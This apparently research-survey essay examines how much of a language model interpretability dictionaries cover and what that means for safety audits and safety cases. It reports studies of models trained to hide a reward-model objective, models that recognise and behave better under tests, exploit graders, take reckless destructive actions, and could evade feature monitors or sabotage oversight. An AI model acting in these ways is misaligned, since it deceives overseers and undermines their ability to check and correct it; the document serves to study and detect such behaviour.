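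Larger models get less complete coverage partly because training dictionaries for them takes more compute. He et al. trained their Qwen3 dictionaries on 14 Nvidia GPUs. They covered the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs at every layer of the models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, but for the 8-billion-parameter model they released dictionaries only for the residual stream in the first nine layers. They say a full set for a large model is still highly resource-intensive.

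The only trillion-parameter model in the table is Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how Goodfire collected activations from one layer of the model for 3 billion tokens, about half the length of English Wikipedia. A simple setup running at 100 tokens per second would have taken nearly a year of GPU time. Goodfire's engineers adapted software built to serve models to many users, which let a machine with eight GPUs process 14,000 tokens per second, and ran the job overnight. The compressed activations filled about 33 terabytes.

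Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder on these activations and used its features to change the model's written reasoning as it ran. This is good evidence that the method works on a model of this size. But Goodfire did not publish a dictionary size or a reconstruction score, so the work provides no figure for how much of Kimi's activity the features explain.

Goodfire also reports that tens of millions of tokens are enough for a useful dictionary in a small model, whereas Kimi needed billions. It attributes this to large models encoding more concepts and finer distinctions, as one would expect if *a* is greater than zero.

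### Cheaper dictionaries and automatic labels

Several developments could raise *b*, most directly a reduction in the memory and time needed to train dictionaries. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, chanind-goodfire tested how much numerical precision a dictionary needs. Storing some of the numbers used in training with 8 or 16 bits instead of 32 cut memory use by more than half and made each step 1.4 times as fast. Recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them saved about half of the remaining memory but slowed training somewhat. Together, these changes made it possible to train a dictionary of just over a million features for Gemma 2 2B on a single GPU. That run lasted only 200 steps, so it shows that the dictionary fits in memory but not that its features are good.

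In a quality test of dictionaries with up to 524,000 features, larger dictionaries scored about the same as smaller ones. Across 113 classification tasks, chanind-goodfire measured how well the best few features in a dictionary could detect a given property of the text. Every dictionary scored between 0.77 and 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing, although the largest had 16 times as many features as the smallest. A detector trained directly on the model's activations scored 0.93. The extra features may represent rarer concepts that the benchmark does not include.

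Wider dictionaries also did worse on unusual activations. chanind-goodfire trained the dictionaries without the first token of each passage, where activations are much larger than normal, and then tested them on those tokens. At full precision, a dictionary of 32,768 features had 2.8 times as much error on these tokens as on ordinary ones, and one of 131,072 features had 17 times as much. Low precision made the results much worse, but rounding the stored numbers up or down at random prevented most of the damage with almost no overhead.

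Researchers may also be able to reduce the storage that training requires. At 33 terabytes a layer, activations for a 60-layer model the size of Kimi would fill about 2,000 terabytes. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) estimates how much less storage researchers need if they reuse activations when training sparse autoencoders with dictionaries of different sizes. It adapts a formula for the diminishing value of repeated text.

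Labelling used to limit coverage even more. At one minute per feature, one person would need about 280 working years to label the 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet. Language models can now write the labels, so the number of named features can grow with computing power instead of staff, but the labels are hard to check. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that predicts it will fire on every "stop" scores highly on a common automatic test, because the test mostly measures whether an explanation catches the cases where the feature does fire. They found that such errors become more severe as dictionaries grow and features become more specific. Automatic labelling may therefore become less accurate as researchers come to depend on it more.

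The same paper also measures how much the explanations capture on their own. Gao and colleagues gave every feature in their GPT-2 Small dictionaries a simple explanation made of token patterns, used it to predict the feature's strength, and ran GPT-2 on the predictions instead of the real values. In the best case, GPT-2 did better than a model that predicts from the previous token alone, but it lost most of the performance that the dictionary itself had preserved. Larger dictionaries with fewer active features did better. Token patterns are very limited explanations, and labels written by today's language models might do much better. Repeating the test on a family of models of different sizes would come close to measuring *b* − *a*.

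The models themselves may also become easier to interpret as they grow. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites Dravid and colleagues (2026), who found that certain groups of neurons that recur across models become more selective in larger ones. This fits the neuron audits, in which Cammarata reported similar results for models of very different sizes. If the finding holds more widely, neurons have an important advantage over dictionaries, because their number is known and the work of labelling them grows in proportion to that number instead of with its square. However, the finding applies to the recurring groups, and the other neurons in a larger model could behave differently.

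### Deeper models, longer transcripts and unspoken reasoning

Other changes push coverage down. Larger models usually have more layers, which affects cross-layer transcoders most because they have to connect pairs of layers. An 18-layer model has 171 such pairs (counting each layer paired with itself), and a 100-layer model has 5,050. With the same number of features per layer and vectors of the same length, the 100-layer model's transcoder would have about 30 times as many output weights.

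Mixture-of-experts models also make it harder to collect enough data on each expert. If a model sends each token to 8 of its 256 experts, an average expert receives one token in 32. A sample of 3 billion tokens then contains only about 94 million for that expert, and far fewer for rarely used experts. A dictionary for the residual stream avoids this problem by treating the experts' combined output as one vector, but it can't show what each expert contributed.

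Longer transcripts give people more to read, because a dictionary produces a separate list of active features for every token, and AI agents may now work for hours on a single task. Gao and colleagues also found that tokens later in a passage were harder to rebuild, possibly because the residual stream carries more features by then. Their passages were only 64 tokens long, so the trend may not continue over thousands of tokens.

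In June 2026, Anthropic published a possible remedy by Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson of the Anthropic Fellows Program. They averaged the residual stream over all the tokens in each conversation turn and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. If 100 features are active at a time, this autoencoder produces 100 activations to read for a 500-token turn, instead of the usual 50,000.

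They trained both kinds on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using a large collection of real chats. In one test, the user asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, and the model wrongly answered 95. The strongest ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic. The strongest turn-averaged feature concerned incorrect answers in number puzzles, which is much closer to what an auditor would want to know. The features stayed useful on turns 150 times longer than the average turn in training.

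Averaging loses detail, although Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. When it had to use the features to pick out the right turn from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones, which often contain specific words from the text. An average over hundreds of tokens could also hide something that happens on only one or two of them. Turn-averaged features may therefore be best for deciding which turns to examine token by token.

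Reasoning that a model never writes down is harder to deal with. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, the Qwen3 study mentioned earlier, found that larger models do more planning of this kind. Longer chains of internal steps are harder to trace even if features explain each step as well as before. With the 20% loss per step from the earlier example, a researcher could follow only 17% of the influence through a chain of eight steps.

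## What partial coverage has found in safety audits

An incomplete dictionary can still help an auditor if it has a feature for whatever is wrong with the model. The clearest evidence comes from models in which researchers have planted a problem, because the researchers know what the auditors should find.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

In March 2025, Anthropic published a blind audit of a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a secret goal involving reward models, which score a language model's answers to shape what it learns in training. According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), the researchers first trained Haiku on synthetic documents about 52 invented biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases, and it began to exploit the other five without being taught to. Haiku had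 apparently learned the general goal of getting high scores from reward models, even when users would prefer something else. The researchers also trained it to hide this goal.

Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that three of them had the model's weights and a sample of its training data. The fourth had only API access, so like outside developers, it could only send the model text and receive its replies.

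| Teams | Access | Found the objective? | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Weights, training data and sparse autoencoders | Yes | Features related to reward-model bias |
| One | Weights and training data, but no autoencoder features | Yes | Writing the start of a private note about what not to mention, and letting Haiku finish it |
| One | API only | No | |

Two teams used features to find the answer quickly, but the third team found it without them. The API team's failure doesn't show how much features help either, because that team also lacked the weights and the data. In a later comparison of eight techniques, feature analysis and searches of the training data were the most effective, but the researchers already knew the answer.

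The dictionary also had an unusual advantage because Anthropic had trained it on text that included the synthetic documents about reward-model biases. The biological weapons experiment described earlier suggests that this would give the dictionary more features for that subject. An auditor of an ordinary model would not know which subject to add to the dictionary's training text, and the model's own training data might never state the problem so plainly.

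Anthropic later repeated the audit with AI agents, which can attempt it many times without remembering the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) reports that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the objective 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. In one run, the interpretability tools led an agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and further tests confirmed it. Across many runs, the interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to success. These repeated runs provide firmer evidence than four human teams can, although Anthropic developed the agents on the same audit it used to test them.

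An outside auditor is more likely to have a general-purpose dictionary. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and examined it with a standard Goodfire dictionary that was not trained on the synthetic documents. They ranked the features by their total activity on the token that introduces the assistant's reply and examined the top 20. One fired when the model exploited any of several biases, such as adding needless decimal places, recommending films or urging users to vote. Two methods that use only the model's text had exposed the objective in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from Anthropic's model, but they almost never worked on the Llama model.

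An auditor could easily have overlooked the feature. In the original Llama, it responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms, so a label based on that text would give no sign of a hidden objective. Sheshadri and colleagues knew what they were looking for, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't. A small follow-up, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, found 43 features whose activity differed between replies that hid the objective and replies that admitted it. The difference disappeared when the analysis averaged over whole conversations instead of just the model's replies.

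### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

One planted objective can't show how often features help, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench* with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery, secret loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. They then trained them all not to confess when asked directly. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could submit up to ten guesses per investigation, and one correct guess counted as a success.

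The agent succeeded about 37% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tools raised this to over 50% without using the model's internals. They used a second language model to write many varied prompts that got the target to write as a user, or to continue plain text, instead of answering as an assistant. Sparse autoencoders helped less.

Autoencoder tools did have one clear success. Some of the models subtly argue against AI regulation when the subject comes up, and in one group of these models the agent never discovered this through conversation alone. The autoencoder tool ran 50 generic prompts and listed the most active features, which included clusters for AI governance, regulatory frameworks and safety policy. From this list, the agent guessed that the model had unusual views on regulation, then confirmed it with targeted questions.

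The low average may partly reflect how the agent used its tools. Sheshadri and colleagues checked each tool's output directly and found that some tools reliably produced the right evidence without improving the agent's success rate. A list of active features is long, and an agent with no prior suspicion has to work out which entries matter. A better auditor might therefore find more with the same dictionary.

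Interpretability tools also helped mainly on the easier targets. Models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were much easier to audit than models that had learned it from example conversations. The Haiku model in the 2025 audit had been trained partly on synthetic documents, so that audit may have been a favourable case for features.

### Features in release assessments

A company that examines a real model before release doesn't know in advance what there is to find. Anthropic has used features most prominently to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so its scores could be misleading.

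Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report published with the model in September 2025, was the company's first system card to use tools from mechanistic interpretability. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, some of the active features seemed to represent that the scenario was artificial. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Even then, it behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

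Suppressing the features changed Sonnet 4.5's behaviour, which is stronger evidence than a list of feature labels. If the features had merely accompanied good behaviour, suppressing them shouldn't have changed it. The result suggests that some of the model's good behaviour in tests depended on recognising that they were tests. Reading its answers could not have established this.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes sparse autoencoder features, attribution graphs and activation oracles (explained below) as practical tools for investigating the model. The researchers again suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. In passages that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic reports that misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts (the standing instructions developers give a model) then increased modestly. Results on other evaluations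 changed little.

Anthropic gives two possible explanations for this. Opus 4.6 may be somewhat more willing to assist with misuse in real conditions than in tests. Alternatively, checking whether a request is a test may be one way it recognises misuse, in which case it would also do this outside tests. thezvi thinks an experiment could distinguish the two fairly easily. Suppression also seems to have reduced the model's written mentions of testing more than its unspoken awareness of being tested. If so, the suppressed representations may have been only part of the mechanism, and the modest changes in behaviour could understate the whole mechanism's influence.

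By April 2026, Anthropic was also using features to monitor training. The card for Claude Mythos Preview has a long section on the model's internals, and Anthropic says its contents include large-scale monitoring of training transcripts and an analysis of destructive actions. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, reports that the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". *Section 4b*, from the same set of summaries, describes an automated pipeline that periodically sampled transcripts from the later stages of training. It used features for deception, distress, awareness of tests and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task's grading to score highly).

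Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes did reckless or destructive things in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internal activity represented these actions as transgressive while it carried them out. This makes it less likely that the model simply didn't know it was overstepping. The card also reports significant rates of evaluation awareness, some of which the model did not express in its text.

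According to Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, the assessment of Claude Fable 5 found hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where the model had plenty of opportunity to exploit the grader. In 6% of episodes, the model actively exploited it. This awareness almost never appeared in the model's text. It affected how Fable 5 presented its work, for example by making it hedge more, but not the code itself.

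None of these findings measures coverage. The 24% is a share of training episodes in one kind of environment, so it doesn't show how much of the model's activity the features explain. The abstract and introduction of the Opus 4.6 card name the interpretability methods but don't estimate how much those methods left unexamined. The Mythos Preview dictionary was for one layer, so it can't include anything that the model represents only in other layers.

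Anthropic's method of searching for features makes it hard to estimate how many go unexamined. According to the *Circuits Updates* of June 2026, its researchers typically start with transcripts that show worrying behaviour and then identify important features active in them. Many of the other active features concern only syntax or particular words. For Opus 4.6, the researchers narrowed the search by comparing contrasting prompts. This is a sensible way to investigate a known incident, but it examines few features unrelated to one.

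### Simple probes for known problems

An auditor who already knows what to look for has simpler tools than a dictionary. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a comparison based on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The simpler tool was a linear probe, which learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each number in an activation vector *x*. The alternative was a sparse probe, which learns weights for a small set *S* of autoencoder features:

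$$\text{dense probe: } w \cdot x + b \qquad\qquad \text{sparse probe: } \sum_{i \in S} w_i\, f_i(x) + b$$

Both probes label a prompt harmful when its score is above a threshold. The dense probe uses every number in the vector, so it could pick up accidental patterns in its training examples, such as a phrase that appears in most of the harmful ones. A probe built from a few meaningful features should be less prone to this. The researchers therefore expected good features to work better on unfamiliar prompts, and they tested this with new jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

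*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* reports that sparse autoencoder features did worse than dense probes, which were nearly perfect. The result made the researchers less confident in their argument for sparse probes and was one of those that led DeepMind's team to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that a dictionary rebuilds the activations imperfectly, so its features contain less information than the original vector, and a sparse probe can't use whatever the dictionary missed. This doesn't guarantee that the dense probe will do better, because a linear probe can't use all the information in the original vector either, and a good dictionary could make a pattern easier to pick out. For harmful intent, though, any such benefit was evidently too small to make up for the lost information.

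Other comparisons had similar results. *Position* describes a study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, that used 113 classification tasks on Gemma 2 9B, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The researchers also made examples scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled, because features might have helped most under those conditions. Features did not beat ordinary probes under any of them. The study itself also reports that features sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of simpler methods did not consistently improve the collection's performance.

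*AxBench* (2025) tests both detection and steering, which means influencing what a model writes. In the detection test, which used 500 concepts, four simpler methods beat the autoencoder, including a linear probe and asking a language model directly. In the steering test, the model might have to mention the Golden Gate Bridge when answering "where should I visit today?" A language model scored each answer on whether it was fluent, relevant and included the concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt and training the model on examples both worked better than strengthening the matching feature.

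Poor feature selection caused part of the failure. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled features with a supervised method, which learns from labelled examples. Steering with these features came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. A dictionary can therefore contain a useful feature that an automated search fails to pick. However, the improved method still did not match LoRA, and it requires knowing the concept beforehand.

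### Finding problems nobody listed

Peng and colleagues accept these results but argue that they test features on the wrong tasks. In detection and steering, the researcher supplies the concept, so a dictionary has many good alternatives. Features should be more useful when the researcher is trying to find the concept. A probe for harmful intent can't reveal that a model is recommending too much bottled water, because somebody has to think of bottled water before training a probe for it.

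Their main example is a study of what makes people click on news headlines, in which researchers did not choose the possible explanations in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe each one. Each description served as a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain subject attract more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, which included asking a language model for ideas, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful. A similar analysis of human ratings used to train language models showed that people often preferred toxic responses.

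Unreliable features can also be useful for discovery. For example, a feature that fires on only half of the headlines about protests (an invented figure) would be a poor protest detector, but it could still lead a researcher to suspect that protests matter. A person or a language model could then label all the headlines directly and test the idea without the feature. In the investigations of bottled water and AI regulation, the agent likewise formed a suspicion from the model's internals and then checked the model's behaviour.

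*AuditBench* is the most direct challenge to this argument. Its agent had to discover behaviours that nobody had named for it, a task where features should do well, but black-box tools did better on average. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, features initially looked promising for spotting accidental correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods achieved similar results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same researchers, argues that the field should judge autoencoders by measurable improvements on useful tasks instead of by reconstruction scores.

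These results weaken the claim that features are the best tool for discovery but not the claim that they sometimes find what other tools miss. An audit can use several methods, so a tool that performs poorly on average may still be worth including if it succeeds where the others fail, as in the regulation case. *AI Safety at the Frontier* defends features on different grounds, arguing that they are properly used as components of circuits, so comparing them with probes isn't quite the right test.

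Discovery still depends on coverage, however. A dictionary can only reveal concepts that it represents in some form, and an auditor is least likely to notice that it lacks features for a subject nobody has thought about.

### Readouts without a feature list

Some newer methods avoid this limitation by describing activations without a fixed dictionary. Activation oracles, which Anthropic introduced in December 2025, are language models trained to answer questions about activations in ordinary language. An auditor can ask what a model is representing at a given point instead of searching through thousands of labels. Activation oracles performed best among the tools in *AuditBench* for examining a model's internals. On one group of models that opposed AI regulation, they raised the agent's success rate from 0% to 88%. However, some of their answers were too general or inaccurate to be useful.

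Anthropic tested the oracles in settings unlike their training, such as finding problems introduced by fine-tuning. Success on these tests doesn't translate into a coverage figure, because the number of possible questions is unlimited. Even if an oracle correctly answers every question an auditor asks, the auditor might not have asked the important one.

Natural language autoencoders, from May 2026, don't need a question. As Kantamneni, kitft and colleagues, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the design, one language model turns an activation vector into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the vector from the description:

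$$x \;\xrightarrow{\text{verbalizer}}\; \text{text} \;\xrightarrow{\text{reconstructor}}\; \hat{x}$$

If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the text must have carried most of the information. Anthropic reports that agents using this tool outperformed baselines when auditing a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without the model's training data. Access to that data had been a large advantage in the 2025 audit, so being able to succeed without it makes the tool more relevant to auditors outside the company that built the model.

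The method has also added to the evidence on evaluation awareness. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that the descriptions indicated Claude recognised a test on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and in under 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to share them. Both figures measure how often this one thought appeared, not how much of Claude's activity the method could read.

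Researchers can still calculate a coverage score for this design by measuring variance explained from *x* and the rebuilt vector, as they do for a sparse autoencoder. But a high score would not prove that the description is true. Dubach notes that the descriptions can contain false claims and depend on which layer they come from, so an auditor should confirm a recurring theme by other means. He also warns against rewarding a model for harmless-looking descriptions, which could teach it to satisfy the reader without changing its behaviour.

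The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic released in July 2026, is much simpler. *Anthropic's New Paper* (2026) describes it as a cheap way to read thoughts that a model has but does not express. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The researchers calculate how the model's final vector responds to small changes in the vector at layer ℓ, average this over many positions in many texts, and use the result to translate the activation into scores for words:

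$$\text{word scores} = W_U\, \bar{J}_\ell\, x, \qquad \bar{J}_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream vector and $W_U$ is the matrix the model uses to turn its final vector into scores for the next token. An older method, the logit lens, applies $W_U$ directly to $h$, as though the remaining layers would leave it unchanged. The highest-scoring words name concepts the model may be using, even if it never writes them.

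Anthropic's October 2026 *Circuits Updates* describes an improved version, the J++ lens. Some positions contribute very noisy values to the average, so the J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each, and learns to discard the clusters that give poor readings. It reveals the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably. The update doesn't report what share of a model's activity either version can read.

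Independent results for the original lens are mixed. In *J-Lens*, a failed replication on two versions of GPT-2, the lens performed worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. It may work better on the much larger models it was designed for. *A review of Anthropic's Global Workspace paper* describes the lens as a straightforward improvement on the logit lens but points out that it reveals a model's variables, not the algorithm that computes them. In the Dallas example, the lens might show "Texas" in the middle layers, but an auditor would still need a circuit to explain how the model got from there to "Austin".

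## How much coverage a safety decision would need

How much of a model people must understand depends on the exact claim behind a safety decision. Auditors with incomplete feature dictionaries have found some planted problems, including a hidden objective, but a company about to release a model usually wants evidence that nothing is seriously wrong with it.

### Three claims about a model

The easiest claim to support is that a model has a problem. Auditors can start from one odd feature and then confirm the problem by testing the model's behaviour. They don't need to know what share of the model they have examined.

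It is harder to show that a known problem is absent. Suppose a company wants to claim that its model doesn't behave better when it recognises a test. Its auditors need features for every way the model might represent being tested, and evidence that those features fire when they should. They need high recall only on this subject and can ignore the rest of the model.

The broadest claim is that no serious problem exists. This claim covers problems nobody has thought of, so auditors can't know in advance which features matter, and they need nearly all of them. They also need to know how the features work together, because harmless-looking parts can combine into a harmful plan.

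The claims justify different decisions. Evidence that a problem is present can justify stopping a release, and evidence that a known problem is absent can justify relaxing one safeguard. Only the broadest claim would justify trusting a powerful model based on interpretability alone.

### Seeing one feature and seeing all of them

A little probability shows how steeply the requirement rises. Suppose a harmful mechanism uses *n* features, and a dictionary contains each of them with probability *c*, independently of the others. Then

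$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-c)^n, \qquad P(\text{all}) = c^n$$

For a mechanism of ten features, the results are:

| Share of all features in the dictionary | Chance that it has at least one of the ten | Chance that it has all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | Practically zero |
| 5% | 40% | Practically zero |
| 25% | 94% | About 1 in a million |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | Nearly 100% | 35% |
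| 99.5% | Nearly 100% | 95% |

If a mechanism uses ten features, auditors with 5% coverage have a 40% chance of seeing at least one of them, while auditors with 90% coverage have only a 35% chance of seeing all ten. The gap widens for larger mechanisms, so with 50 features, 5% coverage gives a 92% chance of seeing at least one and 90% coverage gives a 0.5% chance of seeing them all.

Not every task requires all ten. Someone who only wants to disable the mechanism may need just one essential step. The last column matters to an auditor who has to explain what the mechanism does or show that a suspicious group of features is harmless.

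The middle column is too optimistic if most of the features look innocent. Many parts of a harmful plan would probably be ordinary things such as dates and file names. If only two of the ten features would make an auditor suspicious, 5% coverage gives a 10% chance of including at least one of them. Even a relevant feature can look innocent, as the feature for the hidden objective in Llama 3.3 70B did.

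When an audit finds nothing, how much that result tells us depends on how likely the audit was to catch a problem. Suppose that before an audit, a company thinks its model has a 10% chance of a hidden problem. A clean result lowers that chance to about 6% if the audit would catch such a problem 40% of the time, and to about 0.6% if it would catch it 95% of the time.

### What a clean sample rules out

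Auditors could instead examine a random sample of a model's parts and extrapolate. Cammarata's sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL is large enough to estimate how many neurons have one main meaning, but a sample of that size is a poor way to rule out something rare. If a share *p* of the neurons is harmful, the chance that none of them appears in the sample is $(1-p)^{500}$. Setting this to 5% gives

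$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/500} \approx 0.006$$

If auditors found nothing harmful in 500 neurons, they could say with 95% confidence only that at most about 0.6% of the model's neurons are harmful. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, so up to about 1,800 could still be harmful.

Such a sample could easily miss a mechanism of ten neurons. Auditors would have to examine 26% of the network, or about 80,000 neurons, to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten, and 95% of the network to have the same chance of including one particular neuron. Examining every neuron would then take little more work, and language models could do it for a network this small.

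Accuracy would then be the main difficulty. If a reader recognises a harmful neuron only half the time, finding none in a sample of 500 is consistent with up to twice as many in the network, about 3,700. A reader who wrongly flags one harmless neuron in a thousand would also raise about 300 false alarms to investigate across the network.

### Why independence fails

The ten-feature calculation assumes that the dictionary contains each feature independently of the others. Real dictionaries probably contain or lack the features for a subject together, because those features tend to be similarly common in the training text. In the extreme case, where a dictionary has either all ten features or none, the chance of seeing at least one at 5% coverage falls from 40% to 5%, and the chance of seeing the whole mechanism at 90% coverage rises from 35% to 90%.

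Rarity is a bigger problem, because it lowers the chance that a dictionary contains each feature in the mechanism. If a harmful mechanism's features each appear once in a billion tokens, the rule of thumb from Claude 3 Sonnet implies that a dictionary with 12 million live features will probably contain none of them, even if it covers most of the model's activity. Training a dictionary on specialised text can help, but only with subjects that someone has already identified.

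Training the model can also remove the problems that monitors detect and leave the rest. Suppose a model has 100 bad tendencies and its developer's monitor can detect 40 of them. The developer retrains the model until the monitor raises no more alarms. If this removes exactly those 40 tendencies, the monitor can detect none of the remaining 60, even though its dictionary hasn't changed.

The pressure on a model to evade the features is stronger if the developer includes them in the training objective, because the model can then score better by representing the same thing in a form the features miss. For this reason, Anthropic proposed in 2024 that developers never train on learned features they plan to rely on for a safety argument. Anthropic considered it implausible that a model could learn to evade the features without any such training signal.

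A ban on training on features doesn't entirely remove the problem. A developer who looks at features during training and changes the data whenever something worrying appears is also selecting for models that look clean. This selects much less strongly than training on the features directly, and the developer may fix the real cause. But a clean result after many such rounds deserves less confidence than one from a monitor that nobody has used before.

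### Checking every feature

Chris Olah hoped that interpretability researchers could one day list all of a model's features and check each one, an idea known as enumerative safety. *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Olah co-wrote, explains that people would like to be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive them, but testing its behaviour can't establish this. A complete list of features would let researchers make claims about everything in the model, including that certain kinds of circuit don't exist.

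A list of a model's features would not be enough for a safety decision. A model that understands the world has to represent deception, if only to follow a detective story, so safety can't depend on the absence of a deception feature. The researchers suggested a more complicated claim, that the deception features take no part in particular circuits. Supporting that claim requires knowing how features connect as well as what they are. A billion features form about 500 million billion pairs, although most may never interact.

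This proposal needs almost complete coverage by count, but the best estimates are that a dictionary for one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet covers around 1% or less. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that more work is unlikely to close the gap, because it may be impossible to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to understand. It also points out that people can't explain in detail how they make their own decisions.

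One person probably can't understand a whole model, but enumerative safety doesn't strictly require this. Many readers could each check a small part, and the readers could be AI systems. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda mentions the possibility of having large numbers of advanced AI systems, working as researchers, inspect every feature in detail, but he would rather use them to oversee and control other models. The developer would also have to trust the readers, since a reader able to interpret the subtlest features might be able to lie about them.

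### Proofs that get stronger with understanding

Another approach replaces the inspector's judgement with a mathematical proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal, Kwa and colleagues proved minimum accuracies for small transformers that had learned to pick the largest number in a list.

One way to prove such a claim is to run the model on every possible input. A computer can do this if the inputs are lists of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, because there are only about 17 million lists. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens, far too many for any computer to check. A shorter proof has to use knowledge of how the model works. For example, if researchers can show that an attention head always attends most to the largest number, their proof can cover a huge group of inputs at once.

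The proof must also assume that whatever the researchers don't understand does as much harm as possible, so partial understanding gives a valid but weaker guarantee. The researchers tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds on accuracy.

This is the closest anyone has come to directly linking how much people understand about a model to how much they can guarantee about it. But small unexplained errors can add up enough to make a proof fail. Suppose a model has ten parts, and the unexplained remainder of each can shift the final score by up to 0.1 in either direction. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel and shift the score by about 0.3 or less. A proof has to allow for all ten shifting the score the same way, for a total of 1.0. If the right answer leads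 by 0.8, the proof fails even though the model nearly always gets the answer right.

Frontier models have far more parts than this, and much more of their computation is unexplained. They also lack a formal definition of success. "Returns the largest number" is easy to state mathematically, but nobody knows how to state "does not deceive the user" in a form a proof could use.

### Anthropic's sketch of a safety case

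A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. In *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (November 2024), Anthropic imagined one based on interpretability. The hypothetical model might be able to sabotage its developer's work, hide its behaviour until release or undermine the systems that oversee it. All the evidence is invented, and Anthropic presented the sketch as an aid to research planning, without adopting it as policy. The imaginary developer takes these steps:

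1. It trains dictionaries on every layer and lists concepts related to sabotage, such as deception and secret agendas.
2. It has a weaker, trusted model label all the features, and selects the ones that match the list. It adds features that become active when researchers instruct or steer the model to misbehave.
3. Researchers sort the selected features into moderate concern, such as deception, and high concern, such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan.
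4. The developer monitors these features while people use the model. A high-concern feature ends the session, and more than a handful of such alarms makes the developer withdraw the model.
5. A red team builds models with hidden bad behaviour, and a blue team tries to catch them using the whole procedure.

The developer also checks whether the model behaves well only in tests. It tells the model either that it is being tested or that nobody is watching, and strengthens features related to truth so that the model acts as if it believes what it was told. If the model behaves the same way in both cases, the developer concludes that its good behaviour doesn't depend on recognising tests.

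The sketch requires any dangerous reasoning to activate at least one high-concern feature, but it doesn't require the developer to identify a given share of all features. The developer tests this on three models with planted misbehaviour. Catching all three would be weak evidence, because a method that catches only 37% of such models would still catch all three 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the method catches at least 95% of such models, the developer would need to catch 59 out of 59.

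The red team's models would add to the three, but Anthropic points out that repeating such games takes a lot of resources. After several rounds, the blue team's methods may also fit the planted misalignment too closely. Real misalignment might arise in some other way and look different inside the model.

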